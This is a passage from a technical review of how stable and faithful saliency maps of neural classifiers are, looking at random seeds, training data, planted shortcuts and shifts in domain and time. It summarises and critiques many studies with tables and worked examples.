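They also compared each trained model with an "untrained" one. The averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset were:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

For the gradient-based methods, a trained model's map was about as similar to an untrained model's map as to an equivalent trained model's map. SHAP clearly separated the two cases except for RoBERTa on whole film reviews, where the trained model's map overlapped more with the untrained model's (85%) than with the other trained model's (50%).

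The comparison is weaker evidence against gradient maps than it looks, because the two models in the right-hand column share a trained encoder. Zafar and colleagues made the "untrained" model by taking the first trained classifier and randomising only the layers above the encoder. Randomising the whole network would have been a harder test. They also scored tokens by the length of the gradient vector, which ignores whether a token counts for or against the label. The figures suggest that these gradient maps depend mainly on the encoder and much less on the final layers that choose the label.

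Zafar and colleagues also ran a removal test, removing tokens from highest-scoring to lowest and counting how many removals it took to change the label. Even for untrained models, every method needed fewer removals than a random order. With BERT on film-review sentences, SHAP needed almost half as many as the random order. This may not be a fault in the maps, because an untrained classifier still responds to some tokens more than others, however arbitrarily, and a faithful map should score those tokens highest. A good removal score is therefore no evidence that a classifier has learned anything sensible.

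Class activation maps also change between training runs. Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues trained ten networks to distinguish normal heartbeats from heart attacks in recordings of 96 time steps (*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, 2020). On average, two networks shared 57% of their five highest-scoring time steps. On artificial series marked by a single spike, the average was 80%.

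Some of the disagreement may only be a shift in position, because the receptive field of these networks extends six steps to either side. Two networks could therefore use the same stretch of the curve and compute the same score, but highlight places a few steps apart. If the top five time steps are consecutive, a shift of two steps reduces the overlap to 60%.

When Wickstrøm and colleagues averaged the maps of ten networks into ensembles and compared these ensembles with each other, the shared portion rose to 82% for the heartbeats and 93% for the artificial series. The ensembles were only slightly better at finding the spike. Their ten highest-scoring time steps included 80% of the nine relevant ones, compared with 77% for single networks.

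If an ensemble averages its members' class scores, the average of their class activation maps divides the ensemble's score exactly among the time steps. Wickstrøm and colleagues set negative values to zero and rescaled each map before averaging, so their averaged map lacks this property. They also proposed blanking the time steps where the maps from their ten networks disagreed most. In one heart attack recording, this left only one of three highlighted regions, a steep early rise that doctors associate with heart attacks. The filtered map is a reasonable guide to what the networks have in common, but it can mislead about any single network, which may have relied on one of the blanked regions.

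### Two hundred models per task

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained CamemBERT, a French transformer, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. They computed saliency maps with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) adapted to transformers. The 100 most accurate models had accuracies between 95.4% and 96.6%, but the correlation between their maps was only 0.15 on one text and 0.42 on another.

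Three models labelled the same news article correctly, but two of their maps highlighted mainly punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third highlighted nouns such as "government" and "European Union". A reader shown only one map would have formed a quite different idea of how such classifiers recognise news, depending on which map it was. A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features gave the same map in every run, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

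Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, again trained 200 models per task and kept those with equivalent accuracy. They measured stability by correlation with the mean explanation. For each model, they averaged the maps of all the others and correlated that average with the model's own map, then averaged the correlations:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}\bigl(M_i,\ \bar M_{-i}\bigr)$$

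Correlating each map with the average map is more lenient than correlating pairs of maps, because averaging removes much of the noise. If each map is a common pattern plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average over 100 models corresponds to about 0.5 between pairs. The pairwise correlation of 0.15 that Bogaert and colleagues found would correspond to about 0.38 with the average.

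The simplest task in the study by Loncour and colleagues used ten-word sentences that contained the name "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The researchers kept 100 models, all 100% accurate, whose maps agreed almost perfectly and gave high scores only to the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence made the maps slightly less stable. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7, although a model can still learn this task perfectly.

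A heat map can score only the words that are present, so it can't show that the classifier reacted to a missing one. The models may all follow the same rule, in which case the instability comes from the format of the explanation. The remaining agreement between heat maps doesn't reveal the rule either. In the researchers' example, the average scores were highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

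Stability depended more on the task than on the class. Maps were more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suspect the reason is that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, though the texts in the two tasks also differ in length and language.

### Redundant evidence

Zafar and colleagues suggest that maps may differ between equivalent models because several words in a text support the same label. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), contains a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two features carry the same information, and one training run yields a model that relies more on the first while another yields a model that relies more on the second. A faithful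 ranking must change with the model, so a stable ranking that puts either feature first is wrong for one of the models. To be both faithful and stable, the ranking would have to declare a tie, which would make it incomplete.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. Their theorem concerns a feature's importance over a whole dataset, but the same reasoning applies to the map for a single input when neighbouring readings in a time series are nearly equal, or when a review contains both "great" and "liked".

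### Identical labels, arbitrary gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that agreement on labels places almost no restriction on gradients. For any two-class classifier and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function $g$, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label as the original, but whose score has the same gradient as $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary.

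The proof constructs the second classifier by adding a constant to $g$ in each region where the original label is positive, which makes the score positive throughout. In each negative region, it subtracts a constant to make the score negative. These constants don't affect the gradients. Inside the thin band, it multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks to zero at the boundary, so that the pieces join up.

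For example, let two inputs range from −1 to 1 and let the label be the sign of $x_1$. Choose $g = x_2$. The new score is $x_2 + 1.1$ when $x_1$ is positive and $x_2 - 1.1$ when it is negative. The first is always at least 0.1 and the second at most −0.1, so every label is unchanged. But away from the boundary the gradient is (0, 1), so the map assigns all importance to $x_2$, which never affects the label. The map correctly shows that the score rises with $x_2$, but it is misleading as an explanation of the label.

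The theorem requires only the labels to match, not the scores. Two networks with identical scores on every input must have identical gradients, and therefore identical integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. Attention weights and class activation maps lack it because they depend on how the network computes the score internally, as in the example of the displaced highlights described above.

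A constructed classifier shows only what is possible, so Black and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks with different seeds. One task was to detect seizures in brain recordings of 178 readings, with an accuracy of about 97.5%. Gradient maps of the same recording from two networks shared 12% of their top five readings. Maps of two different recordings from the same network shared 14%. Overlap of the top five is a severe test when neighbouring readings are similar, since a highlight that moves by one step counts as a complete miss. But the rank correlation over all the readings was also low, at 0.32 between networks and 0.29 between recordings. (Leaving out one training example instead of changing the seed altered the maps less.)

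### Whether to blame the map or the model

The easiest check is to run the method again on the same network and input. If the map changes, the method's random sampling is responsible, and drawing more samples should reduce the variation.

If the map changes only when the input does, and the network's predictions are stable, Löffler and colleagues would distrust the method. The two-sensor classifier shows that this rule can lead to rejecting a faithful map. A better check is to occlude, in both versions of the input, the position that lost its highlight. If the output responds the same way each time, the map has changed without a corresponding change in the network, so the map is at fault. If occlusion affects the output in only one version, the network is using the input differently. The usual doubts about removal tests apply, so it helps to try more than one filler.

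To compare maps from networks trained with two different seeds, the tester can remove the inputs each map highlights and measure how both networks' outputs change. If each network's output changes more when its own highlights are removed than when the other's are, each map describes its own network, and retraining has changed what the classifier uses. If network 1's output changes more when network 2's highlights are removed, network 1's map has missed something important. If both sets of highlights matter about equally to both networks, the evidence may be redundant, and the order within each map deserves little trust. With class activation maps, the tester should first widen each highlighted stretch to cover the receptive field, because otherwise a shift in position could look like a difference in evidence.

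If maps vary between networks trained with different random seeds, that doesn't show that a deployed network's map is unfaithful. This variation matters more when someone uses the map to draw a conclusion about the world. For example, a hospital that wants to treat a highlighted rise in a blood measurement as a sign of infection should check that retrained networks use the same rise.

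## How maps depend on the training set

Networks trained on different data give different maps of the same input, as do networks trained with different seeds. A map may also depend on whether the input it explains was in the network's training set. The common claim that a map "reflects the training set" can mean two things, only one of which is a failure of faithfulness.

### One classifier, two highlights

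Suppose a website prints "editor's pick" above many of its favourable film reviews, and a developer trains a classifier on those reviews. The classifier sums the evidence from ordinary words, adds 3 if both "editor's" and "pick" appear, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero.

In "Editor's pick: a dull film", "pick" counts +3 and "dull" counts −1, so the score is 2 and the label is positive. Deleting "pick" lowers the score to −1 and flips the label. A map that highlights "pick" is faithful because it shows the shortcut the classifier relies on. LIME's map likewise showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting".

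In "A fine pick for Sunday", the score of 1 comes entirely from "fine", and deleting "pick" does not change it. A map that highlights "pick" is unfaithful for this input because it shows a pattern in the training set that did not affect the decision. Raw attention could produce such a map if the model had learned to give "pick" a large weight wherever it occurs.

The map highlights the same word in both cases, so a reader can tell them apart only by testing the classifier, for example by deleting the word.

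### Maps from networks that saw the input and networks that did not

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) compared maps of the same image from networks that had and had not been trained on it. They split a dataset into five equal folds and trained five networks, leaving out a different fold each time. For an image $x$, they measured the distance $\delta$ between the map from the network not trained on $x$ and the map from each of the other four. This distance is one minus the absolute rank correlation of the two maps.

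If both networks label the image correctly, a small distance suggests that the evidence does not depend on having trained on that image. The generalisability score, MeGe, averages these distances:

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{average } \delta}$$

The companion score, ReCo, measures consistency. It also uses the pairs in which only one network is right, where Fel and colleagues expect the maps to differ. For a threshold $\gamma$, let $P(\gamma)$ be the share of distances up to $\gamma$ that come from pairs that are both right, and $Q(\gamma)$ the share of distances above $\gamma$ that come from pairs that disagree. Then

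$$\text{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\,[P(\gamma) + Q(\gamma) - 1]$$

For example, suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 when both networks are right and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 when one is wrong. The best threshold is 0.6. Four of the five distances up to 0.6 come from pairs where both networks are right, and both distances above 0.6 come from pairs where one is wrong, so ReCo is 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8.

The table gives results for small photographs in ten classes. RISE scores pixels by running the network on randomly masked copies of the image. The last column is for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than their input does.

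| Method | MeGe, ResNet | ReCo, ResNet | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ have the highest generalisability scores with an ordinary ResNet. Changing the network affected the consistency of gradient maps more than changing the method did. Fel and colleagues warn that integrated gradients may have an inflated generalisability score because the method multiplies both maps by the same image.

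The generalisability scores are reliable only for ranking methods. A distance of one minus an absolute correlation can't exceed 1, so MeGe can't fall below 0.5. But several published scores, including two in the table, are below 0.5, so the researchers must have scaled the distance in a way their formulas leave out.

The test also lacks a control. The two networks in a pair differ in more than whether they saw $x$, since each trained on a fold that the other lacked, and changing the seed alone can alter a map considerably. Isolating the effect of having seen $x$ would require comparing these distances with those between maps from two networks that both saw it. Four of the five networks saw each image, so they could supply that control, but Fel and colleagues excluded those pairs because their maps might agree trivially.

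Neither score measures faithfulness. When the researchers added noise to the networks' weights or trained them on partly wrong labels, both scores fell, while a removal-based score stayed about the same. A map can be faithful to a bad network, so a faithfulness score need not fall in these tests, although the researchers call this a limitation of the removal-based score. ReCo can also penalise faithful maps for being similar when two classifiers disagree. For example, if one classifier treats "sick" as praise and another treats it as criticism, they will disagree about "That film was sick", but both maps should highlight "sick".

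### A bound on the generalisation error of a map

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, proved a theorem, first released in 2024, about the gap between seen and unseen inputs. Let $M_S(x)$ be the map of input $x$ from a network trained on the set $S$, and let $\bar M(x)$ be the average of such maps over all training sets of the same size. The error of a map is its distance from that average, $\lVert M_S(x) - \bar M(x)\rVert$. The stability error $\epsilon$ is the most that this error can change, on any input, when one training example is replaced. The theorem is

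$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error on unseen inputs} - \text{error on training inputs}] \le \epsilon$$

The proof works by replacing one training example with a fresh one and retraining. The old example is now an unseen input, and by definition the error of its map has changed by at most $\epsilon$. Averaging over all the examples gives the bound.

For gradient maps, Ye and Farnia also derived an upper limit on $\epsilon$ that shrinks as the training set grows and rises with the number of training steps. The upper limit for SmoothGrad is smaller, and it falls further as more noise is added to the input. Both limits require training steps that get smaller over time, and either smooth activation functions or noise added to the weights during training.

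Smoothing reduces what Ye and Farnia call fidelity, the closeness of the smoothed map to the original gradient map. Their bound on this loss grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$. But a map can lose fidelity in this sense without becoming less faithful to the network. For the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and misses the input's effect. With $\sigma = 1$, SmoothGrad gives about 0.16, the probability that the noise pushes the input below 1. This score is further from the gradient but reflects the input's effect better.

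The theorem has a similar limitation. It compares each map with an average over networks, not with what the network in use computed.

Ye and Farnia trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared the networks' maps of test images. The 500 highest-scoring pixels had a Jaccard overlap of 0.061 for gradient maps and 0.122 after smoothing. Grad-CAM maps had a visual similarity of 0.872 out of 1, but their top pixels overlapped by only 0.110. High similarity between two blurry maps is therefore weak evidence that their peaks agree. Neither network had trained on the test images, so these figures measure stability, not the gap that the theorem bounds.

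### Leaked and clean test images

Public datasets sometimes contain the same image in both the training and test sets, so researchers can compare how a single network handles seen and unseen images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a widely used collection of brain scans, in which 460 of the 1,600 test images had a near-identical copy in the training set.

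Vangala and colleagues reasoned that a network that had memorised a scan would not need anatomical evidence to label it, so they measured how much of each Grad-CAM or SHAP map fell outside the brain. The average was 29.1% for leaked images and 28.1% for clean ones. If the reported spreads (19.4 and 14.9 points) are standard deviations across images, this one-point gap is well within chance. Removing the leaked images also barely changed accuracy for nine types of network. The researchers conclude that memorisation does not drive the predictions.

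The accuracy result supports that conclusion better than the maps do. The share of a map outside the brain is a coarse summary, because two maps with the same share could highlight entirely different parts of the brain. A network might also recognise a memorised scan by its anatomy. The clean images were not fully unseen either. Of the 201 test images that the researchers could trace to a patient, 95.5% had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

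The 28% outside the brain may indicate a shortcut. The collection combines several sources, and the scans without tumours come from a different source than those with tumours. A simple model given only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, separated the two groups with 95.9% balanced accuracy. The networks never received those properties, but the pixels may carry traces of the source. Some of the 28% may also be spillover from inside the brain, since Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the scan.

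Fel et al., Ye et al. and Vangala et al. experimented only on images. In the closest work on sequences, *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) studied how much a text classifier's prediction on a training example depends on having trained on that example. They estimated how the probability of the correct label would change if the example counted slightly less in training. They then divided this memorisation score among the words with a version of integrated gradients, using a sequence of mask tokens as the baseline.

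The most memorised film-review sentences were atypical. Positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorised tenth of negative sentences, compared with 23% in negative sentences overall. In a negative review that begins by praising a film's "tremendous promise", the praise accounted for most of the memorisation score. The classifier apparently had to learn that this praise belonged to a negative review. Training on such an example matters, so a map of the decision could well differ between a network trained on it and one that was not. But Zheng and Jiang mapped the memorisation score rather than comparing maps of the decision, and they estimated the effect of removing an example instead of retraining without it.

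### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

More direct evidence on sequences comes from planting a shortcut in the training texts and checking whether maps of new texts reveal it. This is the text counterpart of the planted patterns in time series. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, whole reviews from IMDb, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each by 20% with copies of real texts into which they had inserted artificial tokens that determined the label. There were three types of shortcut:

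- **Single token:** one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a further token is present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and their order determines the label.

They trained an LSTM and BERT on each enlarged dataset and tested them on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Accuracy was at least 99.7%, while the same architectures trained on the original data got 50%. The classifiers therefore used the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of the planted tokens appeared in the top one or two places of each map. These are the results for the IMDb reviews:

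| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, input times gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
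| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

No method worked best everywhere. For BERT, the length of the gradient vector was clearly the best score, although researchers often dismiss it because it can't show whether a word counts for or against the label. It was much less reliable for the LSTM, where it ranked the single planted token first in only 37% of cases on toxic comments.

Small implementation choices mattered as much as the method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the entries of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length, the score for a single token on IMDb fell from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. For integrated gradients on the same task, changing the baseline from mask tokens to padding tokens lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.28. A developer who used either of the low-scoring settings could have wrongly concluded that there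 was no shortcut.

The scores for two-token shortcuts are harder to interpret. Every text in the shortcut test contains both tokens, so a classifier that ignored the context token would still be 100% accurate. The training data included texts with only one of the tokens and an unrelated label, which should have discouraged classifiers from relying on a single token, but the accuracy check can't show whether it did. A method that always finds one token and misses the other scores 0.5, but some classifiers may use only that token, in which case the method is faithful.

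*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* tested attention, which Bastings and colleagues did not, on a task with a planted signal. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention pooling classified over 97% of test reviews correctly, which it could do only by using these articles. Averaged over 11 training runs, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, so a reader of the attention maps would hardly have noticed them.

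In another version, only the articles in the second half of a review indicated the label, while those in the first half were randomly changed to all "a" or all "the". The informative articles received 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones about 12.6%, although both made up about 4% of the words. This seems similar to the highlighted "pick" in "A fine pick for Sunday", which resembles the shortcut but does not affect the decision. It may be partly because an LSTM's hidden state at one article can carry information from another.

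The paper recommends testing an explanation method before relying on it, by training a classifier that has to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature. The results of Bastings and colleagues suggest that this test should use the same architecture and a shortcut at least as complex as the one the developer fears.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer who suspects a shortcut can test for it without a map, by adding or removing the feature and rerunning the classifier. Maps would be more valuable for finding shortcuts nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use of maps on images. In one task, a network estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray, and the researchers had added a hospital tag to all the training images of the youngest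 group.

They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it moved more than 85% of other images into that group, and as normal if the figure was below 10%. They then compared maps by a measure of visual similarity that runs up to 1:

- **Detection:** when the tag was present and the network relied on it, gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map showing only the tag.
- **Warning:** on images without the tag, gradient maps from the two networks had a similarity of 0.37. Guided backpropagation maps had a similarity of 0.75, so they gave little sign that anything was wrong.
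- **False alarm:** when the tag was present but the network was normal, gradient maps still had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal tag map.

The false alarms are the evidence of unfaithfulness, because those maps resemble the map of a shortcut the network doesn't rely on. However, 0.56 may overstate the problem, because two mostly blank maps look similar whatever they highlight. A normal network may also still react slightly to the tag.

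A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the lack of a warning on images without the tag isn't a failure of faithfulness. To find the shortcut, a user has to generate a map for an image that contains the tag, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to look for such an image. The user also has no normal network for comparison, and even two normal networks would produce somewhat different maps.

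Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It stayed at 3 when participants were also told about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been told about possible shortcuts and saw a different kind of explanation, which scores named concepts such as "tag". *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

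Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series. The planted-token experiments answer part of the question for text, but they measure whether a map ranks a known token highly, not whether a person unaware of the token would notice it and understand what it meant.

### Following a shortcut during fine-tuning

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small transformers for five epochs (passes through the training data) on film-review sentences and on question–sentence pairs, and computed input-times-gradient maps after each epoch. The drift at each epoch is one minus the rank correlation between that epoch's map and the previous one, averaged over 500 validation texts. The maps count as stable from the first epoch at which the average of that epoch's drift and the next epoch's is no higher than the run's median drift.

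The maps met the stability condition at epoch 3 in every run, but the definition almost guarantees this. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If drift falls steadily, their median is the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$, so the condition is first met at epoch 3 regardless of the exact values. Longer runs or a threshold fixed in advance would show whether the maps really settle early.

Dhayalkar also put a token that indicated the label at the start of 80% of the training texts, leaving the validation texts clean. The token's share of the map peaked near epoch 3, while accuracy on the clean texts was 1 to 4 percentage points lower than without the shortcut. He takes this as a sign that maps can reveal growing reliance on a shortcut while accuracy still looks acceptable. This is useful because it needs only saved copies of the model, but he did not remove the token at each epoch to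 check whether the classifier's reliance on it followed the same curve. Input times gradient was also one of the least reliable methods for BERT in tests by Bastings and colleagues, ranking a single planted token first in only 29% of film-review sentences.

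## Faithfulness on inputs from other domains and later periods

Most of the removal scores so far are for held-out inputs. In practice, someone may use a film-review classifier on restaurant reviews, or on film reviews written ten years later, and it is usually less accurate on such shifted inputs. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that the faithfulness scores of a classifier's heat maps often rose on shifted inputs, though they had expected a fall. The scores of random maps often rose too.

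### Six kinds of review

Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT separately on each of six datasets in two groups. The first group contains film-review sentences (SST), whole film reviews (IMDb) and restaurant reviews (Yelp), all labelled positive or negative. The second contains Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods, labelled positive, negative or neutral. They tested each classifier on held-out reviews from its own dataset and, without retraining, on the other two datasets in its group, for a total of six held-out tests and 12 tests on a different dataset. The Yelp classifier's F1 score (out of 100) fell from 96.9 on Yelp to 86.8 on SST.

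They compared five kinds of map with random scores. Their comprehensiveness score divides the fall in the predicted class's probability by the fall that an all-zero input would cause:

$$\frac{\max(0,\ p(x) - p(x_{\setminus r}))}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

They averaged this over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They treated sufficiency similarly and reversed it, so that higher is better for both scores. Averaging their published comprehensiveness figures over the six held-out and 12 shifted tests gives:

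| Map | Raw score, held-out | Raw score, shifted | Ratio to random, held-out | Ratio to random, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 0.39 | 0.45 | 2.21 | 2.05 |
| Attention | 0.23 | 0.28 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.26 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| Input times gradient | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |

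Under shift, every raw average rises and every average ratio falls by 0.03 to 0.16. These falls are small compared with the variation between individual tests, so they don't show that shift makes maps worse. But they give no reason to read the higher raw scores as an improvement.

The ratio can still move either way in a single test. For the SST classifier, attention's comprehensiveness rose from 0.22 on SST to 0.34 on IMDb, while the random score rose from 0.19 to 0.23. The ratio rose from 1.16 to 1.48, so attention beat random by more on the unfamiliar reviews. When the musical-instrument classifier labelled digital music reviews, attention scored 0.20, slightly below random's 0.23, for a ratio of 0.87.

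Scaled attention scored better than the random baseline in all 18 tests on both scores. The narrowest margin was for the Yelp classifier on SST, where scaled attention had a sufficiency of 0.45 against 0.41 for random.

Attention explained the SST-trained classifier better on IMDb reviews than on SST sentences, but on the same reviews it explained the IMDb-trained classifier better still, with a ratio of 1.94. The SST example therefore does not show that attention explains a classifier better on unfamiliar texts.

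### Why raw scores rise

Part of the rise probably comes from lower confidence. Suppose removing some words reduces the gap between two class scores by 1. If the classifier was 98% confident, its confidence falls only to about 95%, but if it was 80% confident, it falls to about 60%. If its confidence on an all-zero input is 50%, the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.07 in the first case and 0.68 in the second, about ten times as high, even though removing the words had the same effect on the class scores.

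The published calibration figures fit this account. The Yelp classifier's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points on Yelp and 8.5 on SST. If it was overconfident on both datasets, its average confidence was about 99% on Yelp and 95% on SST.

Clipping at zero, which counts any rise in confidence as no change, can also inflate scores. If removing random words raises confidence by 0.1 half the time and lowers it by 0.1 the other half, the average change is zero, but the average clipped fall is 0.05. So if a classifier's confidence varies more when words are removed from unfamiliar texts, even a random map will score higher on those texts.

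Text length affects individual comparisons. An SST sentence averages 17 tokens, so the 2% cut removes one token at most, while on an IMDb review it removes about five. At that cut, attention scored 0.00 on SST and 0.14 on IMDb, while random scored 0.11 on both. Longer texts don't explain the whole rise in the ratio, which also went from 1.55 to 1.86 at the 20% cut. Length can't explain the averages in the table either, because each dataset serves once as the held-out test and twice as a shifted one.

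Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on shifted inputs only if it scores above random, and by as much as possible. Dividing the method's score by the random score cancels anything that inflates both by the same factor, such as a smaller denominator. But a ratio of two averages doesn't show how much the random scores vary, whereas Basu and Chakraborty's repeated random draws do.

### Maps of the same text from different classifiers

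Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the maps that classifiers trained on different datasets produced for the same reviews. For IMDb reviews, the top 20% of tokens for the IMDb and Yelp classifiers overlapped by 68% when ranked by integrated gradients, 46% by attention and 32% by scaled attention. Random maps overlapped by 20%.

Scaled attention had the best removal scores but agreed across classifiers much less than integrated gradients did. Chrysostomou and Aletras take low agreement as a sign that a method is less attached to spurious correlations from training. A simpler explanation is that the two classifiers rely on different words, in which case faithful maps should differ. Zafar and colleagues' results with partly untrained models suggest that the high agreement of integrated gradients may come from the pretrained encoder that both classifiers started from.

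One of their examples is a pantry review that calls a product delicious and well priced. Scaled attention highlights "delicious" for the pantry classifier, but "good" and "would recommend" for the two classifiers trained on music-related reviews. The maps for the music classifiers could be accurate even if they look wrong to a person, since those classifiers may never have learned to rely on "delicious".

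### Accuracy of select-then-predict models

Select-then-predict models classify a text from selected tokens alone, so their accuracy on shifted data shows whether those tokens are still useful. Chrysostomou and Aletras found no significant difference between HardKuma and a full-text LSTM in nine of the 12 tests on shifted data. They found no significant difference between FRESH and a full-text BERT in five of the 12, and only when scaled attention or DeepLIFT chose the tokens.

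The result of nine out of 12 is weaker than it sounds. One of the nine is the SST model on IMDb, where HardKuma's F1 was 65.7 and the full-text model's was 71.9. HardKuma's F1 had a standard deviation of 15.1 across its five training runs, so even a large drop would not have been significant. Another is the IMDb model on Yelp, where HardKuma scored 47.2 and the full-text model 41.0. Both scores are below what random guessing would get on that balanced, two-class dataset.

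The HardKuma model trained on Yelp also kept about 11 tokens per review on both Yelp and IMDb, although IMDb reviews are much longer.

FRESH had the higher F1 in most tests, as one would expect from BERT, but it failed badly in one. Trained on Yelp with tokens chosen by scaled attention, it scored 94.0 on Yelp and 59.3 on SST, where full-text BERT scored 86.8. The classifier had been trained on about 15 tokens per review but received only three or four per input on SST. Scaled attention had beaten random on both removal scores in that test, so those scores did not indicate the failure.

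Across all the tests, removal scores rarely predicted how well FRESH would do. Only four of the 36 rank correlations were significant. But each correlation compares only five methods, so only the strongest relationships would have reached significance.

### News and reviews from later years

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, repeated the experiment across time periods instead of domains. They fine-tuned BERT on the older part of each of six datasets: news topics (AGNews), two collections of fact-checked claims and stories (X-FACT and FactCheck), and reviews of digital music, pantry goods and restaurants. They tested it on held-out texts from the same period and from two later ones. For FactCheck, the training data ended in May 2019, and the two later test sets ended in May 2020 and July 2021.

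They report every score as a ratio to random. The table counts the later test sets, out of 12, in which each method scored above 1:

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 12 | 11 |
| Attention | 10 | 11 |
| Input times gradient | 9 | 11 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 | 10 |
| LIME | 6 | 7 |
| Deep SHAP | 5 | 7 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0 | 5 |

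The passage of time is not the main reason for the low counts. Gradient SHAP, for example, already had below-random sufficiency on five of the six same-period test sets. Scores also did not track accuracy. On AGNews, F1 fell from 89.1 to 85.5 by the last period, while scaled attention's comprehensiveness ratio rose from 2.95 to 3.08. On digital music, F1 fell by 11 points, but the ratio fell only from 2.71 to 2.52.

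FactCheck is the exception. Scaled attention's comprehensiveness ratio fell from 2.85 in the training period to 0.99 and then 1.06, and plain attention's fell from 2.67 to 1.12 and then 1.18. F1 barely changed, at 71.1, 70.6 and 73.5, so someone tracking only F1 would have had no reason to recheck the maps. Zhao and colleagues write that scaled attention beats random by a large margin in all settings, but this is not true on FactCheck.

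It isn't clear that the maps got worse, though. Only ratios were published, so the drop could mean that removing the highlighted words had less effect or that removing random words had more. FRESH, trained on the 20% of tokens that scaled attention ranked highest, scored 72.1 and 74.2 in the later periods, slightly above full-text BERT, so the words were evidently still informative. The most frequent ones had changed over time, from "web" and "site" to "video" and "social".

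### Doubts about sufficiency

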